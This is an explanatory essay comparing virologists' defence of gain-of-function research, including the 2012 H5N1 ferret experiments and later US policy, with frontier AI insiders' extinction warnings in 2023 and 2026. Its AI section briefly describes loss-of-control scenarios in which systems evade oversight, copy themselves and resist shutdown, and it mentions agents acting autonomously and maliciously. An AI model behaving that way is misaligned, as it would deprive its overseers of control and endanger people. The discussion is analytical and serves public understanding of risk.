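# Why prominent AI insiders warn of catastrophe while most virologists defended risky research

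## What are the two disputes, and who counts as an insider?

Critics of gain-of-function research and of frontier artificial intelligence fear that the work could kill people on a very large scale. In virology, the dispute is over experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Most virologists who have spoken publicly about these experiments have defended them. In AI, many of the best-known figures, including heads of the companies that build the most capable systems, have said that the technology could kill everyone. How sharp this contrast is depends a good deal on which virologists and AI researchers one compares.

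### The ferret experiments

Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger trait, usually by altering its genes. It is widespread in the life sciences, and most of its uses are harmless and uncontroversial, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The dispute is about a small subset, gain-of-function research of concern ("risky pathogen research" for short), which could make a pathogen more transmissible or deadlier in humans. People on both sides often say "gain of function" when they mean only this subset, which causes a lot of confusion.

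Two experiments on the bird flu virus H5N1, published in 2012, made the subset notorious. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but by 2012 it had infected at least 600 people since late 2003 and killed more than half of them (Devitt, 2012, *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day*, University of Wisconsin–Madison). Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to mammals at all, and some scientists took its failure to spread among humans as a sign that it posed little pandemic threat.

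The experimenters used ferrets, which cough and sneeze when they have flu and whose airways resemble ours. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam started with H5N1 itself. *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues, 2012) describes how the group introduced chosen mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret, so that it picked up further mutations, until it spread between the animals through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin made a hybrid by putting the H5N1 gene for hemagglutinin, the surface protein a flu virus uses to enter cells, into the H1N1 virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. The group found that four mutations in that protein were enough for the hybrid to spread between ferrets.

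None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, and the antiviral drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) worked against it. Scientific American's *Mutant-Flu Paper Published* reported that Kawaoka's hybrid also killed no ferrets and spread more slowly than the 2009 virus, but that nobody could tell whether it would spread as well between humans.

Kawaoka justified the experiments by saying that people who monitor wild flu viruses could now look for the mutations, and that vaccine developers could prioritize any strain that was accumulating them. Some of the mutations had already appeared in poultry in Egypt and parts of Southeast Asia. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, made a similar argument in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), calling research on what makes H5N1 transmissible "critically important" to preparing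 for a pandemic.

The critics feared accidents and misuse, and they also doubted the benefits. Tom Inglesby, an infectious-disease physician who ran a biosecurity think tank, made all three arguments to a Senate committee in *Biological Security* (Inglesby, 2012). He pointed to the 1977 H1N1 outbreak, which many believe began in a laboratory, and to at least three incidents after the 2003 SARS outbreak in which researchers in high-containment laboratories infected themselves. In at least one, the infection spread to several other people. Seasonal flu infects a billion or more people a year, so he estimated that an engineered H5N1 strain that spread as well could kill hundreds of millions if its fatality rate were anywhere near the 60% seen in confirmed human cases, and millions at a hundredth of that rate. His arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are uncertain because confirmed cases probably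 over-represent the very sick, and spread between ferrets does not guarantee spread between people.

Inglesby gave more concrete reasons to doubt the experiments' practical benefits. Laboratories had submitted only 160 partial H5N1 sequences to the main public database in the previous year, so hardly anyone could spot the mutations in the wild. If someone did find them in a poultry flock, the birds would be culled, as with any H5N1. Vaccine makers would work from whichever strain was spreading. He granted that the experiments had scientific value, and that the surveillance benefit might grow if monitoring improved. Kawaoka maintained that the work had already proved useful, for instance by showing that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

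### The board that changed its mind

The question of whether to publish went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that the US health department had set up in 2004. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding. The board was mainly concerned about bioterrorism, but according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it also worried that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

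In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments. Within days, Kawaoka argued that transmission studies should go ahead "with urgency", The Scientist reported. In February the two groups presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, and both then revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further revision.

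The split on Fouchier's paper was mainly about how to interpret the same ferret experiments. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority concluded the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, so the paper did not give anyone a ready weapon. The minority thought the altered virus looked as dangerous as its wild parent, which kills people, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". Inglesby, who was not on the board, agreed with the six members in the minority. In his view, infection through the air is a poor test of how deadly a virus is, and ferrets that received the virus directly had died. The ferret experiments alone could not establish what the virus would do in humans. The majority also gave weight to the risk that other countries might stop sharing flu data if the United States withheld its own.

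Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that the second meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration of the manuscripts", CTV News reported. David Relman, another of the six, called the letter's points legitimate. NIH replied that the agenda aimed at the most rigorous scientific review possible, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* in CIDRAP News, the news service of the research centre that Osterholm directed. NIH's director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the work, argued for publication at the meeting. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who took the other side from Osterholm, said in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that he found the public health argument compelling. After voting, he sat down exhausted in an empty part of the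 airport and wondered what would happen if something did go wrong.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single system can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build these systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Engineers train a system on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until it produces the outputs they want. Because they don't write its behaviour line by line, they cannot simply read the settings to find out what it will do in a new situation.

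People who fear an AI catastrophe usually have one of two routes in mind, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a very capable system to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the infrastructure a society runs on. The second is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. Loss of control could become more likely through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own more powerful successors faster than people can understand or check them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that present systems could not cause a loss of control, although AI agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the early steps. The warnings are therefore largely forecasts about systems that do not exist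 yet, whereas Fouchier's virus already existed when his critics objected to it.

### Two rings of insiders

An insider is someone who knows the research in question from doing it. An outsider is anyone who must judge the risk without that knowledge, such as a citizen, a legislator, a journalist or a scientist in another field. By this definition Inglesby was an outsider to the ferret work despite his years on pandemic flu, and so were many of the other critics, who came from epidemiology, biosecurity and public health. Outsiders often have little choice but to defer, which means adopting a belief because an expert holds it, without checking the reasons themselves. For example, the board that changed its mind in March 2012 had seen unpublished data and was due to receive a classified security briefing, so no member of the public could have fully checked its reasoning.

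"Insider" can refer to a narrow group or a broader one in each field. In virology, the narrow group is the scientists who do gain-of-function research of concern. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do this work, a handful of them in the United States. The broader group includes all the other virologists, who have never tried to make a virus more transmissible. In AI, the narrow group is the staff of the frontier companies. The broader group also includes university researchers, engineers at smaller firms, and everyone else who does AI research without access to the most capable systems before release.

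It is not always clear which research counts as risky or who counts as an insider. A scientist who spoke to Undark anonymously wanted to study mutations in a weakened form of the Covid-19 virus and did not think the work belonged in the risky category. NIH sent the proposal for special review anyway, and the reviewers turned it down. Both fields also have prominent spokesmen whose knowledge of the work is partly second-hand. Collins and Fauci oversaw the funding of the ferret experiments but did not do them, and a chief executive such as OpenAI's Sam Altman directs frontier research more than he carries it out.

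Kawaoka and Fouchier are the counterparts in virology to Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The 156 virologists who published a commentary defending their field in 2023 correspond to AI researchers at large. Comparing Amodei's warnings with that commentary doesn't show that AI people are frank and virologists are not, because it compares the head of a frontier company with a list drawn from a whole profession.

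The mismatch matters because the rings differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose. Frontier staff work with systems that nobody outside has seen, so the outer ring in AI has to take a good deal on trust. Virologists in the outer ring could read the ferret papers, including the methods, once journals published them. A strict rule on risky pathogen research would end the main work of a few laboratories, but the wider field also had reason to worry. After the US government paused funding in 2014, Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on ordinary seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. A virologist who had never worked with H5N1 could therefore oppose new restrictions out of self-interest, or out of justified annoyance at how clumsily officials had applied the last ones. A comparison that mixes the rings may reflect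 these differences rather than differences between the two fields.

### Chronology

- December 2011: The NSABB advises the journals to leave key details out of both ferret papers.
- January 2012: Influenza researchers announce a 60-day halt to H5N1 transmission experiments.
- March 2012: The NSABB reverses itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's.
- April 2012: Collins and the US health secretary accept the new advice, The Scientist reports.
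- May 2012: *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper.
- June 2012: *Science* publishes Fouchier's.
- July 2014: Critics calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group ask for a risk-benefit assessment; virologists answer with a rival statement, Scientists for Science.
- Autumn 2014: The US government pauses new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and certain coronaviruses.
- 2017: A federal review process replaces the pause.
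- Early 2020: Covid-19 spreads worldwide, and some researchers privately wonder about a laboratory accident.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Early 2023: The 156 virologists publish their commentary.
- March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2023: Heads of leading AI companies sign a one-sentence statement that names extinction as a risk of AI.
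- May 2024: The Biden administration issues a broader policy on risky pathogen research.
- May 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research".
- July 2026: A new US policy bars federal funding for such research, as described in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026).
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a warning that AI could kill everyone.
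- November 2026: The 120 days that US agencies have to issue guidance on the July policy run out.

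## How united were virologists in defending the work?

Virologists who signed public statements between 2012 and 2023 mostly agreed that research on dangerous pathogens should continue and that scientists should have the main say in regulating it. They agreed less about individual experiments, and some of the best-known signatories had also backed a pause or asked for an independent review of the risks. The idea that the field was nearly unanimous comes largely from these statements. Signing was voluntary, so it matters who signed and what they endorsed.

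### The voluntary pause

The scientists closest to the ferret experiments stopped that kind of work for a year. On 20 January, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced an initial 60-day pause in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*. The 39 signatories, including Kawaoka, agreed not to do research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They did not promise to postpone the two papers, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

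The signatories showed little sign in the letter of having changed their minds. They wrote that they needed to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research", and they described the public's worry about an accident as a "perceived fear". Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, had promoted the pause with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and they modelled it partly on a halt that genetic engineers had agreed to in 1975. Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers were also worried about governments stopping the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The pause was a real concession to critics, but it was also a way for the researchers to keep control of the decision.

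Osterholm praised the pause and correctly predicted that 60 days would be too short. In February, experts at the World Health Organization's meeting recommended that it continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for future work, and the researchers agreed. In October, the organisers Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had now met the conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for all the others. They wanted to look for further mutations, test other mammals such as guinea pigs, and find out whether the virus becomes less deadly as it adapts to mammals. They granted that the benefits "may or may not result in immediate applications", and they agreed that nobody should do this work without proper facilities and oversight.

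Expert bodies in different countries disagreed about the proper facilities for much the same kind of virus. Dutch government advisers thought an enhanced version of biosafety level 3 was enough for Fouchier's laboratory, while Canada's public health agency decided that an H5N1 virus able to spread efficiently between people belonged in level 4, the highest.

The pause ended on 23 January 2013, when 40 scientists who had joined it declared it over for countries that had dealt with the safety questions. The United States was not yet one of them, so Kawaoka had to keep waiting, while Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund. "The benefit outweighs the risks," Kawaoka told reporters, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Richard Webby, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and another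 of the 40, said the biggest lesson was that scientists could do better at highlighting the benefits.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. He said that people with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings held during the pause. *Nature*'s editors, who had published Kawaoka's paper, agreed that an independent analysis was still missing, and noted that the nuclear power industry routinely makes formal, quantitative risk assessments. They also said that, over the year, the claimed benefits had been scrutinized more closely and the safety measures better explained.

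Osterholm had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full. He worried that less careful laboratories might copy the work, and said, "All we have to do is be wrong once." But he also said the research should be done and that Fouchier and Kawaoka were two of the best people to do it.

The pause is good evidence that virologists in the narrow group would make sacrifices under pressure, since some lost a year or more of experiments. It is weaker evidence that they doubted the work, because they set the terms themselves and lifted it without the independent assessment critics had asked for.

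### Two rival statements in 2014

Critics kept asking for a formal evaluation of the risks and benefits. In December 2013 more than 50 researchers requested one in a letter to the president of the European Commission, as Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reported. The signatories included Ian Lipkin, who studies infectious diseases at Columbia University.

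The American campaign began the following summer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and a co-author had used data on how often laboratory workers catch the pathogens they handle to argue that each risky study carried a small but real chance of starting a chain of infections, perhaps even a pandemic. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the data and so overstated the danger. In July 2014 Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. US government laboratories had just had a run of embarrassing accidents, which helped him. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone had found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room.

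According to Undark, some people at the meeting wanted to ask the government for a moratorium, while others thought that too hostile to experiments and wanted only a rigorous risk-benefit analysis of future work. The final text drew on both positions. In it, Attaran, Bloom and colleagues wrote that experiments creating potential pandemic pathogens "should be curtailed" until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits, along with a comparison with safer methods. Hundreds of scientists eventually signed it. Arturo Casadevall, a physician and microbiologist who had just lost his seat on the NSABB, was one of the original signatories.

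Many virologists took this as an accusation that their work was unsafe. On *This Week in Virology*, a podcast that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) sponsored, the Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello announced plans for a website that would reject the need for a risk-benefit analysis. He reasoned that nobody can know in advance where the next good result will come from, so nobody should tell scientists what to work on. His co-host Dickson Despommier wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science.

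The statement that appeared on the site was milder than the podcast. The signatories, who called themselves Scientists for Science, wrote that research on potentially dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely" and is essential for understanding, preventing and treating disease. They said an accurate risk-benefit analysis is difficult because the results are often unexpected and build up over time. They also called for open and constructive debate. The first 36 signatories came from several countries and included Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. Hundreds more people signed later.

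The signatories did not specifically mention gain-of-function studies, as CIDRAP News noted, although the dispute over those studies had prompted their statement. A virologist who wanted to keep working on Ebola could sign without having any view on whether to make bird flu spread between ferrets. The hundreds of signatures therefore show broad support for work on dangerous pathogens, but not how many signatories supported the few experiments in dispute.

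In 2015 Fouchier put the objection to risk estimates more bluntly, saying that he preferred "no numbers" to "ridiculous numbers". His objection has some merit, because the chance of a very rare accident is hard to estimate from a short record, and an exact-looking figure can mislead people who don't know how uncertain the inputs are. But Kawaoka had already compared the risks and benefits when he told reporters that the benefits outweighed the risks. Leaving out the numbers makes that comparison harder for others to check. Lipsitch and his co-author had published their numbers, so virologists could attack the data behind them.

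### What the 156 virologists signed

The best-known evidence of unity is *Virology under the Microscope*, a commentary by Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues published in the *Journal of Virology* in January 2023. They wrote it partly for a new US Congress that they expected to hold hearings on virology. They feared that some politicians would use the hearings to discredit the field and "add fuel to an anti-science, fear-based movement".

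Most of the work they defended was never in dispute. They listed 22 useful gain-of-function experiments, including bacteria that make insulin, plants that survive drought, viruses that attack tumours and even a virus that improves lithium batteries. Only two are the kind of experiment that critics had attacked. One is the ferret work on H5N1, and the other is a study that gave a SARS virus the spike protein of a bat coronavirus to find out whether such bat viruses threaten people. The list is a fair answer to anyone who wants to ban gain-of-function research in general, but it doesn't help much with the narrower question, because people who object to the ferret experiments don't object to using bacteria to make insulin.

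The authors conceded a point about risky pathogen research that their critics often overlook: "There are clearly experiments where the risks outweigh the benefits." They added that it is important to have ways of preventing such experiments, but gave no example there. In many cases, they wrote, risky research can clearly help with vaccines, antivirals and pandemic preparation, and these benefits "often far outweigh the theoretical risks". They said the dangerous experiments are rare and that the government, universities and most scientific journals already review them strictly.

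The authors also accepted that governments should reassess safety policy often, but they objected to Congress writing the policy into law. They argued that because the science is so complicated, such decisions "should not be legislated", and scientists with the relevant expertise should consider them fully first, with "appropriate oversight from Congress". This position concerns who should decide and leaves open how strict the rules should be. A signatory could want some experiments stopped and still think a statute is a bad way to do it, for instance because politicians might define the forbidden work too broadly or take years to correct a mistake.

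Lipsitch told Undark that articles of this type typically tell the public to stay out of a matter for virologists to settle, which he called "wildly inappropriate", and that their authors have described him and other scientists as unqualified. He slightly overstates the case against the 2023 commentary, which left a role for Congress and for the local community members who sit on university biosafety committees. But he is right that its authors wanted virologists and their colleagues to have the most influence over rules for their own work.

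The commentary's list of signatories makes it harder to treat them as a bloc. Nine years earlier, Casadevall, one of the six lead authors, had joined the call to curtail the riskiest experiments until someone had assessed them. Imperiale, another lead author, had found the vote on the ferret papers a great strain. Anice Lowen, a flu virologist at Emory University and also a lead author, had signed the 2012 pause, as had at least three other signatories. Neither Fouchier nor Kawaoka signed the commentary, but some scientists who study how flu spreads between mammals did, so it represents the wider field, with a few members of the narrow group.

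Lowen signed the 2023 commentary but also accepted tighter rules. When the Biden administration broadened its policy on risky pathogen research in 2024, she called the expanded scope "reasonable", Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. She also expected more reviews and slower research, and thought some instructions were ambiguous. That year many of the 2023 authors published a second commentary, arguing that recommendations for more oversight were already having a chilling effect. Felicia Goodrum, an author of both, said that some colleagues who study coronaviruses or flu had stopped work for up to six months while reviewers considered the risks. Such delays are a serious problem for a graduate student with a thesis to finish.

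### Agreement and disagreement within the field

The American Academy of Microbiology, a think tank within ASM, brought supporters and opponents of the research together in an online workshop in May 2023. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) summarised the workshop in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*. The participants found that research on infectious agents is necessary, and that risky pathogen research is a very small part of biology but "raises legitimate concerns about biosafety and biosecurity risks". They asked for clearer terms, common standards of safety training and reporting, and for scientists to be more open with the public about risks and rewards.

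One participant said that everyone had agreed on more than 90% of the issues. Agreement was that high partly because the issues included studying infectious agents and training laboratory staff, which hardly anyone in the dispute opposes. The remaining issues caused the whole controversy. Casadevall and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how people weigh estimated risks against benefits that nobody can foresee, which depends partly on personal values. If they are right, expertise in virology will not resolve the dispute on its own, because knowing more than other citizens about what a mutation does to a virus gives a virologist no special authority on how much danger to strangers a possible vaccine is worth.

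Virologists also gave different accounts of what the ferret experiments had produced. In 2011 Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, emphasised that it was weaker than its wild parent. Imperiale agreed that a virus may become less virulent as it becomes more transmissible, but he warned against assuming that it always will, citing SARS-CoV-2, which became more transmissible without its virulence changing much. Troy Sutton, who studies flu transmission at Pennsylvania State University, said nobody could be sure whether an accidental release would have started an outbreak.

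They also differed on the benefits. Sutton thought the experiments had been useful because Kawaoka and Fouchier found different mutations with similar effects, and all the relevant ones were in the same surface protein. He said researchers now check that protein when a new H5N1 virus appears, and viruses with such changes get priority for vaccine development. This answers Inglesby's doubts about surveillance better than the original promise to watch for particular mutations, because it can work even if wild viruses acquire different mutations from those found in the laboratory. It still depends on people collecting and sequencing the viruses. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, whose laboratory did the bat coronavirus study, also saw value in the ferret work, but he considered it a drawback that the papers gave others a template for making flu spread between ferrets.

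Sutton and Imperiale both signed the 2023 commentary but gave different advice about H5N1, which by late 2024 had infected more than 60 people in the United States, most of them dairy and poultry workers. Sutton argued that gain-of-function research could help prepare in case the virus started to spread between humans. Imperiale suggested that health authorities might simply begin stockpiling vaccines.

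### Virologists and colleagues who wanted stricter rules

Simon Wain-Hobson is the clearest example of a virologist who publicly broke with his field. Since January 2024 he has written weekly essays on risky virology for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for strict and independent regulation. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the July 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He was pleased that it covered experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and any attempt to bring back the 1918 flu virus, and that scientists would have to weigh risks and benefits before applying for money. In his view, the field had gone "full steam ahead" for 20 years with too little reflection and with help from senior officials at Fauci's institute.

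He blames ASM in particular for what he calls its "defense of privilege", and says politicians stepped in because the society would not engage. He writes polemical essays for a campaigning organisation, so his claims need checking, but ASM's claims need it just as much because the society lobbies on behalf of microbiologists.

Many of the other well-known critics work in neighbouring fields. David Relman, who voted with the minority on Fouchier's paper in 2012, is a microbiologist and infectious-disease physician at Stanford. He and Lipsitch also helped write *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023), a submission to the White House on possible changes to the oversight rules. They and their co-authors submitted it as individuals, with 22 further signatories. Ebright and Bryce Nickels, who co-founded Biosafety Now, are molecular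 biologists.

Virologists can easily dismiss critics from outside their field, and they do know better on some points, such as whether a particular mutation is likely to cripple a virus. But an epidemiologist such as Lipsitch is at least as well placed to judge whether an escaped virus would cause a pandemic and how often laboratory workers infect themselves. The first question depends on how epidemics grow, and the second is a matter of records and statistics.

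The critics also disagree with one another. Nickels complained to Undark that more measured reformers such as Lipsitch are "insiders" who try not to hinder research, so their proposals aren't very strict. He favours strict fines for scientists who ignore biosafety standards, and he readily admitted that many academics and biosecurity professionals oppose his ideas. Nicholas Evans, the bioethicist who wrote the first draft of the Cambridge group's statement, had moved the other way by late 2024. He suggested that his side and Scientists for Science make peace and jointly oppose a Senate bill. The bill would have required a new board, with members chosen by the president, to approve risky research before the government could fund it.

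Private doubts are much harder to count. Undark reported that in early 2020 some pathogen researchers wondered among themselves whether a laboratory accident had started the Covid-19 pandemic. But a scientist could suspect an accident in this one case and still support well-contained experiments elsewhere.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The day after the US government announced the new policy, ASM (2026) said it supported "a robust oversight process" but that the ban would make the country less prepared for outbreaks. It objected to broad definitions, heavy penalties and an unclear line between "dangerous" research, which loses its funding, and "potential" dangerous research, which goes to a review board. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer and a lawyer by training, was slightly more positive in CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten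 oversight of foreign collaboration*. He called the policy a step toward holding the rest of the world to American standards, but he wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

Wain-Hobson dismissed the society's complaint about broad categories as "nonsense", because an expert report had already set out seven categories of worrying research in 2004. But a list of experiments that deserve extra scrutiny may not be a good list of experiments to ban, and researchers still need to know whether the policy covers their work. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, shared some of the society's worry. He said the government could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which summarises a report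 in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the aim was to discourage all research into infectious diseases.

Some of the affected projects make that fear easier to understand. NIH had suspended 40 of them in 2025 as possibly dangerous and said it would keep them suspended, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report. About half involved tuberculosis, which usually spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Others studied only the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens. A virologist could object to a policy with these effects and still welcome the end of the ferret experiments.

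The early coverage quoted few practising virologists and relied mostly on an epidemiologist, an immunologist and a lawyer. ASM represents microbiologists of every kind, many of whom never work with viruses, so its statement is a poor guide to what virologists as a group think of the ban.

### The 2024 expert survey

An anonymous survey could avoid some of the problems with signed statements, and one large survey included virologists. For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 (15%) in 47 countries. They were 74 virologists, 78 epidemiologists and 16 specialists in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics. The researchers excluded countries that Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia, because experts there might have feared reprisals.

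A survey of experts, including virologists and epidemiologists, covered where Covid-19 came from, where the next pandemic was likely to come from, and how governments should respond to the answers. On average, the experts put the probability that Covid-19 had spread naturally from animals at 77%, and that of a research-related accident at 21%. Virologists and epidemiologists did not differ significantly on this. 96% of the virologists and 85% of the epidemiologists thought the next pandemic would most likely have a natural origin. About half of all respondents said that major gaps remained in research on Covid's origin, a view more common among the epidemiologists.

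None of these results measures support for risky experiments. A virologist who is sure that Covid-19 came from an animal market may still think it reckless to make bird flu more transmissible, and one who suspects a laboratory accident may think the experiments should continue under better containment. Even the prediction about the next pandemic is weak evidence, because one person could accept a 5% chance that research will cause it while another finds that far too high.

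The answers about regulation are more relevant. Of the 168 experts, 116 suggested at least one specific change in how governments deal with pandemics, and the great majority of those 116 wanted more aggressive measures. Of the 83 people who answered a final open question, 18 called for tighter controls on handling dangerous pathogens and 10 warned against safety rules that would stifle research. So stricter rules had considerable support among people who volunteered an opinion. But "more aggressive measures" included monitoring animal markets and tracking infections, and many of the suggestions were answers to a hypothetical question about what to do if Covid-19 turned out to have come from a laboratory. In those answers, the experts often mentioned laboratory safety protocols and less often research on dangerous pathogens itself.

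Wain-Hobson read the survey as proof of a "silent minority" that will speak out if guaranteed anonymity. He took the 21% to be the share of respondents who favoured an accident, but it is the average probability that all the respondents gave. About one in five did put the chance of an origin other than natural spread at 50% or more. But Ackerman and colleagues did not compare the anonymous answers with what the same people had said in public, so they can't show that anyone was hiding a view. Wain-Hobson's better point was that a third of the respondents claimed to be familiar with an invented paper that the researchers had included in a list of studies on Covid's origin.

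That leaves the signed statements as the main evidence that virologists were united behind the work. They show that many virologists were willing to defend their field by name and far fewer to criticise it, but not what share of the profession would have supported Fouchier's experiment in a secret ballot. Goodrum says many of her colleagues are now reluctant to speak about these issues because they fear harassment, and some have read messages saying they should be dead. Wain-Hobson thinks young scientists are too vulnerable to act as whistleblowers. If both are right, those who stayed silent include both supporters and opponents, in unknown proportions.

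## How widely do AI insiders share the extinction warnings?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the best-known public statement by AI insiders. In one sentence, it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed it, according to TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the neural networks behind today's systems.

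These signatures have some of the same weaknesses as the virologists'. The sentence gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, since a 1% chance of everyone dying would already justify a large effort. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, read the sentence as a precautionary call to map the risks of future AI. The analyst Kashyap Kompella said such letters contain "an element of hyperbole" because they are meant to persuade the public. But the signatories named the danger in dispute, whereas Scientists for Science defended work on pathogens in general and never mentioned the contested experiments. Three of the AI signatories also ran frontier companies, so they belonged to the narrow group that does the riskiest work.

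### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon brought the warning to a far larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives and senior researchers choose more sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

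That claim covers his colleagues' beliefs as well as his own. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he didn't accuse either of faking it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

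Two senior researchers still at Anthropic quickly backed him, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how to supervise advanced systems, said extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, though outsiders cannot check this.

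Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and said that "most people could die" if that happened. His forecast is conditional, and its worst outcome is short of extinction. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week.

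The BBC asked Hinton how likely AI is to wipe out humanity in the next ten years. According to International Business Times, he said one in ten "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In a later interview with Channel 4 News he gave no number and spoke of "a significant chance". Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He has compared the present course to Russian roulette, and in May he warned of extinction again, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

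On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reported that Altman had already told his staff he was open to slowing down. Neither proposed that his own company stop development altogether.

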